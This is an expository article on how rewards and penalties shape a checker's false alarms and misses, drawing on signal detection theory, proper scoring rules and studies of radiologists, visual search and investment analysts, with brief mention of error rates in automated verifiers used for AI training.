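# Mechanism design for accurate verification: how rewards and penalties shape a checker's false alarms and misses

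## What a checker does and the two ways it can be wrong

A checker examines an item and gives a verdict. The checker may be a person, a firm or an AI model, and the item may be a company's accounts, a manuscript, a claim circulating online, a computer program or almost anything else that can have a fault. Somebody else, whom economists call the principal, then relies on the verdict. Investors rely on auditors, journal editors rely on referees, and a company that trains a language model relies on a program or a second model to mark the answers. In the simplest case, which most of the theory assumes, the principal also decides what the checker earns and what it can lose.

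A checker either flags an item as faulty or passes it as sound. Real verdicts are often richer, since a referee can ask for revisions and an auditor can qualify an opinion, but most of the difficulties already arise with two verdicts. The checker raises a false alarm when it flags a sound item, and it commits a miss when it passes a faulty one. Some errors will occur as long as the evidence is imperfect, and the checker's rewards and penalties affect how many there are and which kind is more common. Choosing those rewards and penalties well is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have their own information and interests.

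### The four outcomes

Suppose 100 items in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, and a checker flags 80% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Sound items | 90 false alarms | 810 correct passes | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty, in this case 10%. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, which is 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, which is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

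That last figure is low because of the base rate, even though the checker gives the right verdict on most items of either kind. Sound items outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so a small error rate among the sound items produces more flags than a high success rate among the faulty ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were faulty, the checker would score 8 hits and 99 false alarms at the same error rates, and its precision would drop to 7.5%. In the original batch, a pass is correct much more often than a flag, since only 20 of the 830 passed items, about 2.4%, are faulty.

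Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is 89%. A checker that passed all 1,000 items without reading them would be 90% accurate but would find no faults.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulated a decision-maker who gains 10 points for each correct answer, loses 15 for a false alarm and loses 1 for a miss, with faults in half of all cases. The most accurate policy was right 84% of the time and earned 7.1 points per decision. The policy that earned the most, 7.5 points, flagged fewer cases and was right 82% of the time. So a principal who cares about consequences can sensibly prefer the less accurate checker, which is one reason paying for correct verdicts can go wrong.

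### Skill and threshold

The numbers in the table reflect two separate properties of the checker, its skill and its threshold. Skill is how well the checker's evidence separates faulty items from sound ones. The threshold is the probability of a fault above which the checker flags an item. Signal detection theory, which developed from statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s, gives a way to measure the two separately.

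The theory treats the evidence on each item as a score, a degree of suspicion. Faulty items score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The checker picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. In the simplest version both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The formula for this distance, written d′, is

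d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For the checker in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses a memory test to show how easily people confuse skill with threshold. Two hypothetical participants look at faces they have seen before and new ones. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but calls half of the new ones old. Averaged over old and new faces, A is 84% correct and B 74%, so A seems to have the better memory. But d′, which measures skill, is 2.0 for both, and B says "old" on weaker evidence. Wixted lists incentives among the things that can move a person's threshold. This is the most direct way payoffs can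 affect a checker's errors, because moving the threshold changes the mix of false alarms and misses without changing skill.

We can use the same arithmetic to work out how the checker in the running example would behave with the same skill but a different threshold. It actually behaves as if it flags whenever the probability of a fault exceeds about 15%.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
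|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 95 | 5 | 285 | 25% | 71% |
| About 15% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% | 89% |
| About 51% | 50 | 50 | 15 | 77% | 93.5% |

The highest threshold gives the best accuracy but lets half the faults through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does to the principal. It might suit an editor with many spare manuscripts, but it would be alarming in an aircraft inspector. Lynn and Barrett describe the general pattern, in which a checker should require more evidence before flagging when faults are rare or false alarms are harmful, and less when faults are common or misses are harmful.

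Threshold and precision are easy to confuse because both are probabilities that a flagged item is faulty. The threshold is the lowest probability at which the checker still flags an item. Precision is the average probability across everything it flags, including the obvious cases, so it is higher.

These figures depend on equal-width bell curves, which real data often don't fit. Wixted mentions a more robust measure of skill for such cases, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. A larger area means the checker is better at separating faulty items from sound ones.

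Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the principal needs a more skilful checker. Skill depends partly on effort, since a referee who works through the proofs has better evidence than one who reads only the abstract. Payoffs can therefore affect skill as well, if they make the extra work worthwhile.

### Other names for the two errors

Different fields use different names for the two errors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, calls a miss an "incorrect acceptance" and a false alarm an "incorrect rejection". According to the standard, an incorrect rejection makes the audit less efficient, because the auditor would ordinarily do more work and reach the right conclusion. An incorrect acceptance makes the audit less effective, because it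 prompts no such extra work and a real misstatement goes undetected.

"False positive" and "false negative" are the most common terms for these errors and the easiest to misread, because "positive" can have opposite meanings in different fields. In medicine or fraud detection, it usually means that the test detected a problem, so a false positive is a false alarm. In much research on AI training, it means that the checker accepted an answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, a language model produces answers, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checkers, defines a false positive as rewarding an incorrect response, which is a miss, and a false negative as rejecting a correct one, which is a false alarm.

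This use of "false positive" to mean an accepted wrong solution is widespread. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies the term to AI judges that give credit for wrong solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) applies it to faulty programs that pass their tests, and cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A reader who took these for false alarms would conclude that the tests are too strict, when they are too lenient. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) avoids this confusion by using the phrase "accepted errors".

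Precision and recall depend on which verdict counts as "positive". For rule-based checkers of mathematical answers, Gupta and Joshi report precision of at least 0.99 and average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. At least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are therefore correct, and they reject an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers. These figures don't directly measure the share of wrong answers the checkers catch. For the same set of verdicts, the checker in the running example has a precision of 47% if "positive" means flagged and 98% (810 out of 830) if it means passed.

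### What the principal's rule has to achieve

The economist Leonid Hurwicz began the theory of mechanism design in 1960. He defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' introduction to the subject, gives auctions as the standard example, with bids as the messages. In checking, the message is the verdict, and the outcome includes what the checker earns. The principal chooses the rule first, knowing that the checker will respond in whatever way serves the checker best.

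Three facts about the checker make the choice hard. Only the checker knows what it saw in the item. The principal can't see how much effort it puts in. And its interests differ from the principal's, because careful work takes time and a flag may start an argument with whoever made the item.

Hidden effort and divergent interests together produce what economists call moral hazard. Ellingsen (2016), in *Contract theory*, illustrates it with motor insurance. A fully insured driver may grow careless, and the insurer cannot see every careless act. Both conditions are necessary for the problem to arise. An insurer could safely give full cover to a driver who was equally careful with or without it, and an insurer who saw everything could refuse to pay for recklessness. Similarly, a principal cannot tell a pass given after ten hours' reading from a pass given after none. The usual remedy is to tie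 pay to some imperfect measure of performance, such as whether a fault is found later. Ellingsen adds that the harder it is to observe effort, the less pay should depend on performance, since the agent's pay would otherwise depend heavily on luck.

Limited liability, a cap on what the checker can lose, restricts the principal further. Without a cap, the principal could try to deter misses by threatening a ruinous fine for each one. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, impose the strict form, in which the checker never pays anything, and also set a ceiling on the reward. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) keeps strict limited liability but has no upper limit on payment. A ceiling stops the principal from getting more effort simply by multiplying every reward. With both bounds, all the incentive has to come from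 the gap between the highest and lowest payments.

Within these limits the rule must give the checker reason to look carefully, to report truthfully what it found, and to flag at a threshold that suits the principal. A rule can manage one of these and fail at another. Liu and Saona illustrate truthful reporting with an analyst who states the probability r that a project will succeed and earns 100[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75, and says so, expects to earn 81.25. Saying 0.5 instead earns exactly 75 either way. Honesty pays best on average, and economists call a rule with this property, whatever the analyst happens to believe, a proper scoring rule. (A sufficiently cautious analyst might still take the certain 75, so a rule that is proper for someone indifferent to risk may not be proper for everyone.)

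Yet the same rule may do little to encourage effort. Suppose the principal used it for the 1,000 items, with r as the probability of a fault. A checker that opened none and reported the base rate of 10% each time would be truthful and would average 91 out of a possible 100. Perfect knowledge of every item would add only 9 points. If the effort of acquiring that knowledge outweighed the 9 points, a checker interested only in its pay would leave the items unread.

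The threshold is a separate problem, and it is more serious when the checker reports only "flag" or "pass". The checker then applies its own threshold, which the principal can change only through the payoffs, mainly the penalty for a false alarm relative to the penalty for a miss. A principal who receives honest probabilities can choose the threshold and apply it to the reports.

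## How the ratio of the two penalties sets the threshold for flagging

Suppose the principal fines the checker an amount F for each false alarm and M for each miss, and correct verdicts bring neither fine nor bonus. The checker examines an item and puts the probability of a fault at p. If it flags the item, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so it expects to lose (1 − p)F. If it passes the item, it expects to lose pM. Flagging is the cheaper verdict when (1 − p)F is smaller than pM, which rearranges to

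p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 50% when the two penalties are equal, 10% when the penalty for a miss is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, and 80% when the penalty for a false alarm is four times the penalty for a miss.

Only the ratio of the penalties matters. Fines of 1 and 9 give the same threshold as fines of 100 and 900, so a principal who doubles both in the hope of fewer misses will not get them by this route. (Larger fines may still persuade the checker to look harder, which is a separate effect.)

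Most real checkers also earn something for being right. The rule keeps its form if F and M stand for gaps between payoffs:

F = payoff for a correct pass − payoff for a false alarm

M = payoff for a hit − payoff for a miss

The payoffs in Lynn and Barrett's simulation, for example, give gaps of 25 and 11 points, so the best threshold there is 25/36, or about 69%. A flat fee for each item, paid whatever the verdict, cancels out of both gaps and leaves the threshold unchanged. A bonus for every correct verdict changes the threshold because it adds the same amount to both gaps, which brings their ratio closer to 1. With fines of 1 and 9, the threshold is 10%, but a bonus of 10 for each correct verdict turns the gaps into 11 and 19 and raises the threshold to about 37%. Adding such a bonus to carefully chosen penalties therefore weakens their effect.

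The base rate does not appear in the formula because p already takes it into account. It does affect how suspicious an item must look before p reaches the threshold. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, give the standard result for two bell curves of equal width. In the notation used here, the best cut-off is

cut-off = ln[(sound items / faulty items) × (F / M)] / d′,

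measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive number means that the checker should demand more evidence than the midpoint provides. The base rate and the penalties enter as a product, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

The checker in the running example has a d′ of 2.12. Its best results on the 1,000 items, for different penalties, are as follows.

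| Penalty for a miss | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for a false alarm | 50% | 51 | 49 | 16 |
| 3 times | 25% | 71 | 29 | 52 |
| 9 times | 10% | 86 | 14 | 130 |
| 99 times | 1% | 99 | 1 | 475 |

These are four points on the checker's curve of hits against false alarms, known as the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. Raising the penalty for a miss moves the checker along the curve towards more hits and more false alarms, and each further hit brings more false alarms than the last. Going from equal penalties to a ratio of nine adds 35 hits and 114 false alarms, an average of just over three false alarms per hit. Items at the 10% threshold bring nine false alarms for every hit, which is where a principal who minds a miss nine times as much as a false alarm should want the checker to stop.

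No choice of penalties will produce 86 hits and 16 false alarms from this checker unless its skill improves. With the miss penalty still nine times the false-alarm penalty, a checker with a d′ of 3 would produce 93 hits and 60 false alarms, and one with a d′ of 1.5 would produce 77 hits and 204 false alarms. The weaker checker flags more items than the original (281 against 216) and also misses more faults. Its evidence distinguishes sound items from faulty ones less well, so more sound items stay above the 10% threshold.

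A threshold slightly off the best one adds little to the total penalty. The original checker, with its 20 misses and 90 false alarms, behaves as if a miss were about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the true ratio is nine, with a penalty of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The checker's total penalty is then 270, compared with about 260 at the best threshold and about 460 at the equal-penalty threshold.

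### Rare faults and rewards for finding them

The formula predicts that the checker will miss a larger share of faults if faults become rarer and the penalties stay the same. With equal penalties, the checker in the example should catch 86% of faults when half the items are faulty, 51% when a tenth are, and 13% when one in a hundred is.

People do miss more targets when targets are rare, though not to this degree. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined this effect in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. Cutting the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. In a later experiment with simulated X-ray images of luggage, searchers missed more targets when targets were rare but also raised fewer false alarms, because their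 threshold had moved while their skill, measured by d′, had not changed significantly.

By the same formula, the cut-off stays at the midpoint if the penalty ratio M/F equals the ratio of sound to faulty items, which is 9 at a base rate of 10% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) tested whether payoffs can offset rarity in this way. They asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied both how often it appeared and what people gained for finding it or lost for missing it. Detection fell as the object became rarer, and larger rewards for detection restored it. A model of a reward-maximising searcher predicted detection rates in every condition, and people learned the best strategy quickly. The researchers suggest that employers could design rewards to obtain a chosen detection rate for rare but vital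 targets, such as cancers in medical images. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* likewise found that reward diminishes the effect of rarity.

Applying this outside the laboratory would take very lopsided payoffs. Fewer than 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks are real targets (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*), so the ratio would have to exceed 99. False alarms would also rise again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets by other means, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one worked, which was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, as moving along the curve would.

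### People respond, but usually too little

In many experiments, people move their threshold in the direction the payoffs favour but stop short of the best position. Psychologists call this conservatism.

Locke and colleagues tested ten people, including three of the researchers, who judged whether a faint striped pattern tilted left or right. Each person completed 700 trials in each of seven conditions. The chance of a right tilt was 25%, 50% or 75%, and a correct answer earned 2, 3 or 4 points depending on the direction of the tilt. The researchers told participants the odds and the points beforehand, gave feedback after every trial and paid a bonus of up to $20. They set the difficulty so that d′ was about 1. Eight of the ten people shifted their threshold too little in response to both the odds and the points. Five of those eight fell significantly further short for points than for odds,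 and one showed the reverse, but the average difference across the group was not significant.

People lost few points by adjusting too little. When a correct answer earned 4 points for one direction and 2 for the other, and both directions were equally likely, a person with a d′ of 1 who ignored the difference would average 2.07 points per trial. Moving to the best cut-off would raise that to 2.19, and moving halfway would raise it to 2.16. People who notice little improvement may stop adjusting, which is one explanation Locke and colleagues consider.

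It cannot explain the results of a "security patrol" experiment, in which shifting the threshold too little led to many of the errors that students were told to avoid. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, showed 112 students computer-generated "suspicious" people, then asked them to pick those people out from a mixture of old and new figures. The figures looked so alike that students could barely tell old from new (average d′ of 0.13). In some blocks, the instructions said that a flagged person would only be questioned and searched, so students should avoid misses and flag whenever in doubt. In others, security forces would hunt the person down and probably injure them, so students should avoid false alarms. With so little evidence to go on, the safe course was to flag nearly everyone in the first case and nearly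 no one in the second. Without feedback, students still missed 31% of the suspicious people when told to avoid misses, and flagged 39% of the innocent ones when told to avoid false alarms.

Because the consequences were imaginary, a second experiment with 234 students added a version with money. Every correct answer earned 10 cents. In some blocks a miss lost 20 cents and a false alarm lost nothing, and in others the penalties were reversed. When misses were penalized, the difference between a right and a wrong answer was 30 cents for an old figure and 10 cents for a new one, so the best policy was to call a figure old if the chance that it was old exceeded 25%. When false alarms were penalized, the best threshold was 75%. Half the figures were old, so calling every figure old when misses were penalized would have earned an average of 5 cents a figure, while calling a random 70% of them old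 would have earned 2 cents. Without feedback, students missed between 28% and 29% of the old figures in those blocks, and money shifted their answers no more than the patrol story did. Feedback after each answer helped, but the rate of costly errors stayed at around 20%.

### Why they stop short

Ackermann and Landy (2014), in *Suboptimal Decision Criteria Are Predicted by Subjectively Weighted Probabilities and Rewards*, attribute conservatism to the way people perceive payoffs and odds. Their participants looked for a target that could appear in either of two places, each with its own probability and reward. People favoured the better-paid or likelier place less than they needed to in order to earn the most money, but the size of their shifts fitted a model in which they weighed rewards and probabilities subjectively. Navalpakkam and colleagues go further, claiming that people behave optimally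 in their own task once the model allows for non-linear perception of rewards. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Navalpakkam and colleagues define "optimal" by the searcher's own valuation, and someone who values money unusually can be optimal in that sense and still earn less than they could.

The checker may perceive a different penalty ratio from the one the principal sets. Suppose one penalty is nine times as large as the other but feels only three times as bad. The checker in the running example will then use a threshold of 25% and produce 71 hits and 52 false alarms, instead of the 86 and 130 the principal wanted. If perception were the only problem, the principal could correct for it by setting a higher ratio.

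The patrol results make it doubtful that this remedy works in general. A checker with almost no skill should give nearly the same verdict every time, even if the penalties differ only slightly. Without feedback, the students' cut-offs averaged about half a standard deviation from neutral. Those cut-offs would be right only if a penalty gap of 30 cents felt barely 10% larger to the students than one of 10 cents, which is hard to believe.

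Kantner and colleagues think instead that people rely too much on their own evidence, even when they can tell it is poor. Green and Swets, who wrote the founding treatment of signal detection theory, had similarly suggested that a participant may feel it would be irresponsible to give the answers they could have given without looking. Overconfidence would have much the same effect, because the best cut-off depends on d′. Students who mistakenly believed their d′ was about 2 would have put their cut-offs roughly where these students did. In a third experiment, Kantner and colleagues removed the evidence altogether by telling students before one patrol that an equipment fault had prevented them from seeing the suspicious people at all, but costly errors fell only modestly.

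People may also care about being right for its own sake. In the first patrol experiment, only 30% of the figures were suspicious, and feedback raised students' miss rate by about 10 percentage points in the blocks where misses were the serious error. The researchers infer that feedback taught students how rare suspicious people were, so they guessed "innocent" more often, which improved their accuracy but defeated the purpose of the patrol. When half the figures were suspicious, feedback reduced misses. Three participants in the study by Locke and colleagues also leaned towards accuracy when the odds favoured one answer and the points favoured the other.

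Averages hide large differences in how far people shift their threshold. In *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020) report that some participants shift very well and others do not shift at all. They tested people repeatedly, in two of their experiments on ten separate days over six weeks, and found that how far a person shifts is a stable trait. It was consistent across memory and visual tasks, and it hardly mattered whether instructions, payoffs or base rates gave the reason to shift. Personality, motivation and performance on other cognitive tests did not explain it. Participants who shifted too little could still apply a very strict standard when reporting high confidence, so Layher and colleagues conclude that they were unwilling rather than unable to shift further.

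If so, the same penalties will change some checkers' thresholds a lot and others' not at all. A principal could choose checkers partly by how they respond, or ask them for probabilities and apply the threshold itself. *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* gives some support for the second option. It found that people who made too little use of base rates in their decisions used them more fully in their confidence ratings. But the payoffs for verdicts can distort those ratings. In the study by Locke and colleagues, which paid nothing for accurate confidence ratings, many participants became more confident in the better-paid answer, even though a larger reward is no evidence that an answer is correct. A principal who wants usable probabilities would do better to pay for them directly, with a proper scoring rule, than to attach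 unequal penalties to verdicts and also ask for confidence ratings.

### Separating skill from the weighting of errors

Outside the laboratory, two checkers may flag different numbers of items because they weigh false alarms and misses differently or because one is more skilful. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu developed a way to tell these explanations apart in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022) and applied it to radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays in US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments.

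The method requires cases to reach the radiologists more or less at random, so that each sees about the same share of patients with pneumonia. It also requires some misses to be discovered later. The researchers counted a miss when a radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia and the patient received that diagnosis within the next ten days.

The running example shows how the numbers of flags and misses can be enough to reveal a difference in skill. Suppose one checker flags 170 of its 1,000 items and misses 20 faults, while another flags 200 and misses 30. If both batches contain 100 faulty items, the first checker has 80 hits and 90 false alarms, and the second has 70 hits and 130 false alarms. A difference in how the checkers weigh the two penalties could not produce this pattern alone, because a checker that lowers its threshold without losing skill flags more items and misses fewer faults.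 The second checker must be less skilful, with a d′ of about 1.6 instead of 2.1.

The radiologists showed the same pattern. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also tended to miss slightly more, though they should have missed fewer if all the radiologists were equally skilled. Miss rates varied widely, from 0.2% of patients at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

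Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which radiologists differ in skill and in how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. On average, the radiologists acted as if a miss were about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 13%. The ratio ranged from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th, so thresholds ran from about 15% down to 11%. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed more patients because they were less sure which patients were healthy and regarded a miss as the worse error, like the weaker checker in the example above.

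If a hospital told radiologists who diagnose too often to diagnose at the average rate, the less skilled among them would clear more doubtful cases, and they already miss more than their colleagues. In the model, policies that improved skill did better than uniform guidelines.

The estimated cost ratios depend on the assumption that each radiologist sets the best cut-off for their own skill and their own view of the two errors. The laboratory results give some reason to doubt this. A radiologist who thought a miss 15 times as bad but adjusted their cut-off too little could look the same in the data as one who thought it 7 times as bad and adjusted fully. The study also did not vary what radiologists earned or risked, so it measures how they weighed the errors under existing conditions, not how much a change in penalties would affect their decisions.

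## Making careful checking worth its cost

The threshold formula takes for granted that the checker has looked at the item. Looking takes time, and a checker can give a verdict without it, by passing everything or by flagging everything. Neither of these lazy strategies requires any effort. A checker interested only in its pay will look at an item if

expected pay after looking − cost of looking > expected pay from the better lazy strategy.

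The gain from looking is the difference between the checker's expected payments with and without looking, and the principal wants it to exceed the cost of looking. A larger flat fee doesn't help, because it raises both payments equally. Scaling up every payment would help, but limited liability and the principal's budget restrict that. From here on, every payment lies between 0 and 1.

### Paying for accuracy and balancing the lazy strategies

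Suppose examining an item gives the checker a yes/no signal with the error rates of the running example, indicating a fault in 80% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones. If every correct verdict pays 1, a checker that follows the signal earns an average of 0.89 per item. A checker that passes everything unread averages 0.90, so careful checking earns less than not checking, even before counting the effort it takes.

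Now suppose a hit pays 1, a correct pass pays 1/9 and either error pays nothing. Flagging everything and passing everything each earn 0.10 per item. Following the signal earns 0.17, with 0.08 from hits and 0.09 from correct passes, so the checker will look if looking costs less than 0.07 per item. We call this balanced pay because the two strategies that skip looking earn the same amount.

The reason it works can be seen from the payoff gaps F and M of the last section. Compared with passing everything, following the signal gains 0.08M from the faults it finds and loses 0.09F through false alarms. Compared with flagging everything, it gains 0.81F and loses 0.02M. The gain from looking is the smaller of

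0.08M − 0.09F and 0.81F − 0.02M.

With M at its maximum of 1, raising F reduces the first expression and increases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at F = 1/9.

A checker with graded evidence does better under accuracy pay, because it can flag only the items that are more likely faulty than not. The checker with a d′ of 2.12 would then earn about 0.935 per item, a gain of 0.035 over passing everything. Under balanced pay, its gain would be 0.071. The table shows other penalty ratios, with the largest payment fixed at 1.

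| Penalty for a miss relative to a false alarm | Better lazy strategy | Gain from looking, yes/no signal | Gain from looking, graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Pass everything (0.90) | None | 0.035 |
| 3 times | Pass everything (0.30) | 0.05 | 0.054 |
| 9 times | Either (0.10) | 0.07 | 0.071 |
| 99 times | Flag everything (0.10) | None | 0.003 |

The difference in expense is even larger. If a careful look takes $7 worth of the checker's time, accuracy pay must be about $200 for each correct verdict, and the principal spends about $187 per item. Balanced pay must be about $100 for a hit and $11 for a correct pass, and the principal spends an average of $17 per item. That is still $10 more than the look costs, an excess economists call a rent, because the checker could have earned $10 without looking.

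Checkers can usually choose how much effort to put in. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a worker can make its error rate as low as it likes, but that each further reduction costs more than the last. The worker pays a flat penalty for any wrong answer a supervisor detects, so it improves until the next small improvement would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. A flat penalty is a form of paying for accuracy. When only a tenth of items are faulty, a worker who passes everything already has an error rate of 10%, so the penalty has to motivate it to get below that.

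### The V-shaped scoring rule

Balanced pay is the best possible rule for this purpose, even if the checker may report any probability instead of only "flag" or "pass". The proof starts from a way to draw proper scoring rules, which reward a checker most for reporting its honest probability.

A graph can show how the checker's expected pay depends on its belief that an item is faulty. Each report gives a straight line on this graph, because its expected pay is the average of what it earns if the item is faulty and what it earns if the item is sound, weighted by the belief. At each belief the checker chooses the report with the highest line, so its expected pay follows the upper edge of all the lines, which is a convex curve, one that bends only upwards. Conversely, any such convex curve can be produced by a proper scoring rule, so choosing a proper scoring rule amounts to choosing a convex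 curve.

Without looking, a checker's belief stays at the base rate, while looking moves it above or below, to values that average out to the base rate. The gain from looking is the average height of the curve at those later beliefs, minus its height at the base rate. If the later beliefs all lie on one straight stretch of the curve, the gain is zero. Accuracy pay produces a curve with a single bend, at 50%. The yes/no signal leaves the checker's belief at either 2.4% or 47%, both below the bend, so looking doesn't raise its expected pay.

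The limits on payments restrict how much the curve can bend in total. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, proved that the best use of this limited bend is to put all of it at the base rate, which gives a curve shaped like a V. For a checker that either looks or doesn't, no other proper rule with the same payment limits offers a larger gain. If π is the base rate and q is the checker's belief after looking, the gain is

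average of max(q − π, 0) / max(π, 1 − π).

In the example, q is 47% for the 17% of items that the signal marks as faulty. The formula gives 0.17 × 0.37 / 0.9, or 0.07, as before. Li and Libgober (2023) explain in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* that the kink belongs at the base rate because moving it raises an idle checker's pay by more than a working checker's.

The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − x)² for a reported probability r, so the curve of expected pay bends equally at every belief. Most of that bend is at beliefs where it adds little to this checker's gain from looking. The gain is 0.028 with the yes/no signal and about 0.041 with graded evidence, roughly 40% and 57% of the gain under balanced pay.

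A principal needs to know only the base rate, which it can estimate from past items, to set up the V-shaped rule. Li and colleagues show that an error in the estimate reduces the gain by at most three times the error. That guarantee is weak when faults are rare. If the principal thought 5% of items were faulty when the true figure was 10%, it would pay 1/19 for a correct pass, and the gain with the yes/no signal would fall from 0.07 to 0.023. Overestimating does less damage here, since a guess of 20% would leave a gain of 0.058.

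### Due diligence before a recommendation

In *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, Keppo and Li (2025) study a firm that pays a junior analyst to investigate a possible investment and recommend for or against it. The firm cannot see how thorough the analyst was, but it eventually learns how the investment performed. It learns this even if it declined to invest, because a competitor may fund the company or the company may go public. The analyst's pay can therefore depend on both the recommendation and the return.

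If the firm rewarded an analyst only when a recommended investment did well, an analyst with bad news would still recommend investing, since advising against the deal would earn nothing. Häfner and Taylor (2018), in *Contracting for Research*, identify a similar problem, where the rewards needed to motivate research also give the researcher a reason to overstate the findings. In the running example, a checker that earned 1 for a hit and nothing for a correct pass would flag everything. Keppo and Li prove that if the cost of better information rises at an increasing rate, the firm never needs more than two positive payment levels. Usually, one rewards "invest" followed by a high return, and the other rewards "decline" followed by a low one.

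Their analysis also covers outcomes that only roughly indicate whether the analyst was right. In their numerical example, a good investment returns 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, while the probabilities for a bad one are 60%, 20% and 20%. A return of 1 is equally likely in both cases, so it contains no information about the quality of the advice, and paying for it would waste money. The best contract pays 1/6 when the analyst recommends an investment that returns 2 or rejects one that returns 0. It induces perfect accuracy and leaves the firm with 1.1 after paying the analyst. The best contract that gives the analyst a share of returns achieves 75% accuracy and leaves the firm with 1.008.

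Li and colleagues look for the largest incentive within a payment limit, whereas Keppo and Li count every payment as a cost to the firm. A firm may then prefer a somewhat less accurate analyst, because the last improvements in accuracy are the most expensive to induce and may prevent too few bad investments to justify the expense.

### Several criteria at once

Many checkers assess an item on more than one criterion. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the example of peer grading, in which students mark each other's proofs for correctness of the statement, correctness of the proof and clarity. The obvious way to score such a checker is to compare its report with the truth on each criterion and average the results.

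Averaging scores across criteria can remove most of the incentive to read a submission. Suppose there are ten criteria, each met by half of all submissions, and reading a submission has a 10% chance of revealing whether it meets each one. Under an average of ten V-shaped scores, reading adds 0.05 to the reader's expected score. Li and colleagues propose scoring the reader only on the criterion where the reader's report implies the highest expected score. Reading then adds about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that it reveals at least one criterion, and the whole score depends on that one. They prove that the best rule of this kind always provides at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, whereas averaging over n criteria may provide only about 1/n of it.

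In one peer-grading scheme, students predict how likely a submission is to meet each criterion, and course staff supply the true marks. The scoring rule rewards students most for spotting unusual mistakes. If 90% of submissions meet a criterion, a student who is certain that this one fails it expects to score 0.5 more than without reading it, while a student who is certain that it passes expects to gain less than 0.06.

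The scheme assumes that a student who decides to read will get information on all the criteria. If each criterion took separate work, a student could look for one striking mistake and ignore the rest. For that case, Li and colleagues describe an extension that requires the student to predict several criteria correctly.

### When the best pay for effort sets the wrong threshold

Balanced pay makes the checker's threshold equal to the base rate. In the running example, the threshold F/(F + M) is (1/9)/(10/9), or 10%. But the threshold that suits the principal depends on how much harm each error does, not on the base rate. The two thresholds match in the example only if a miss harms the principal nine times as much as a false alarm.

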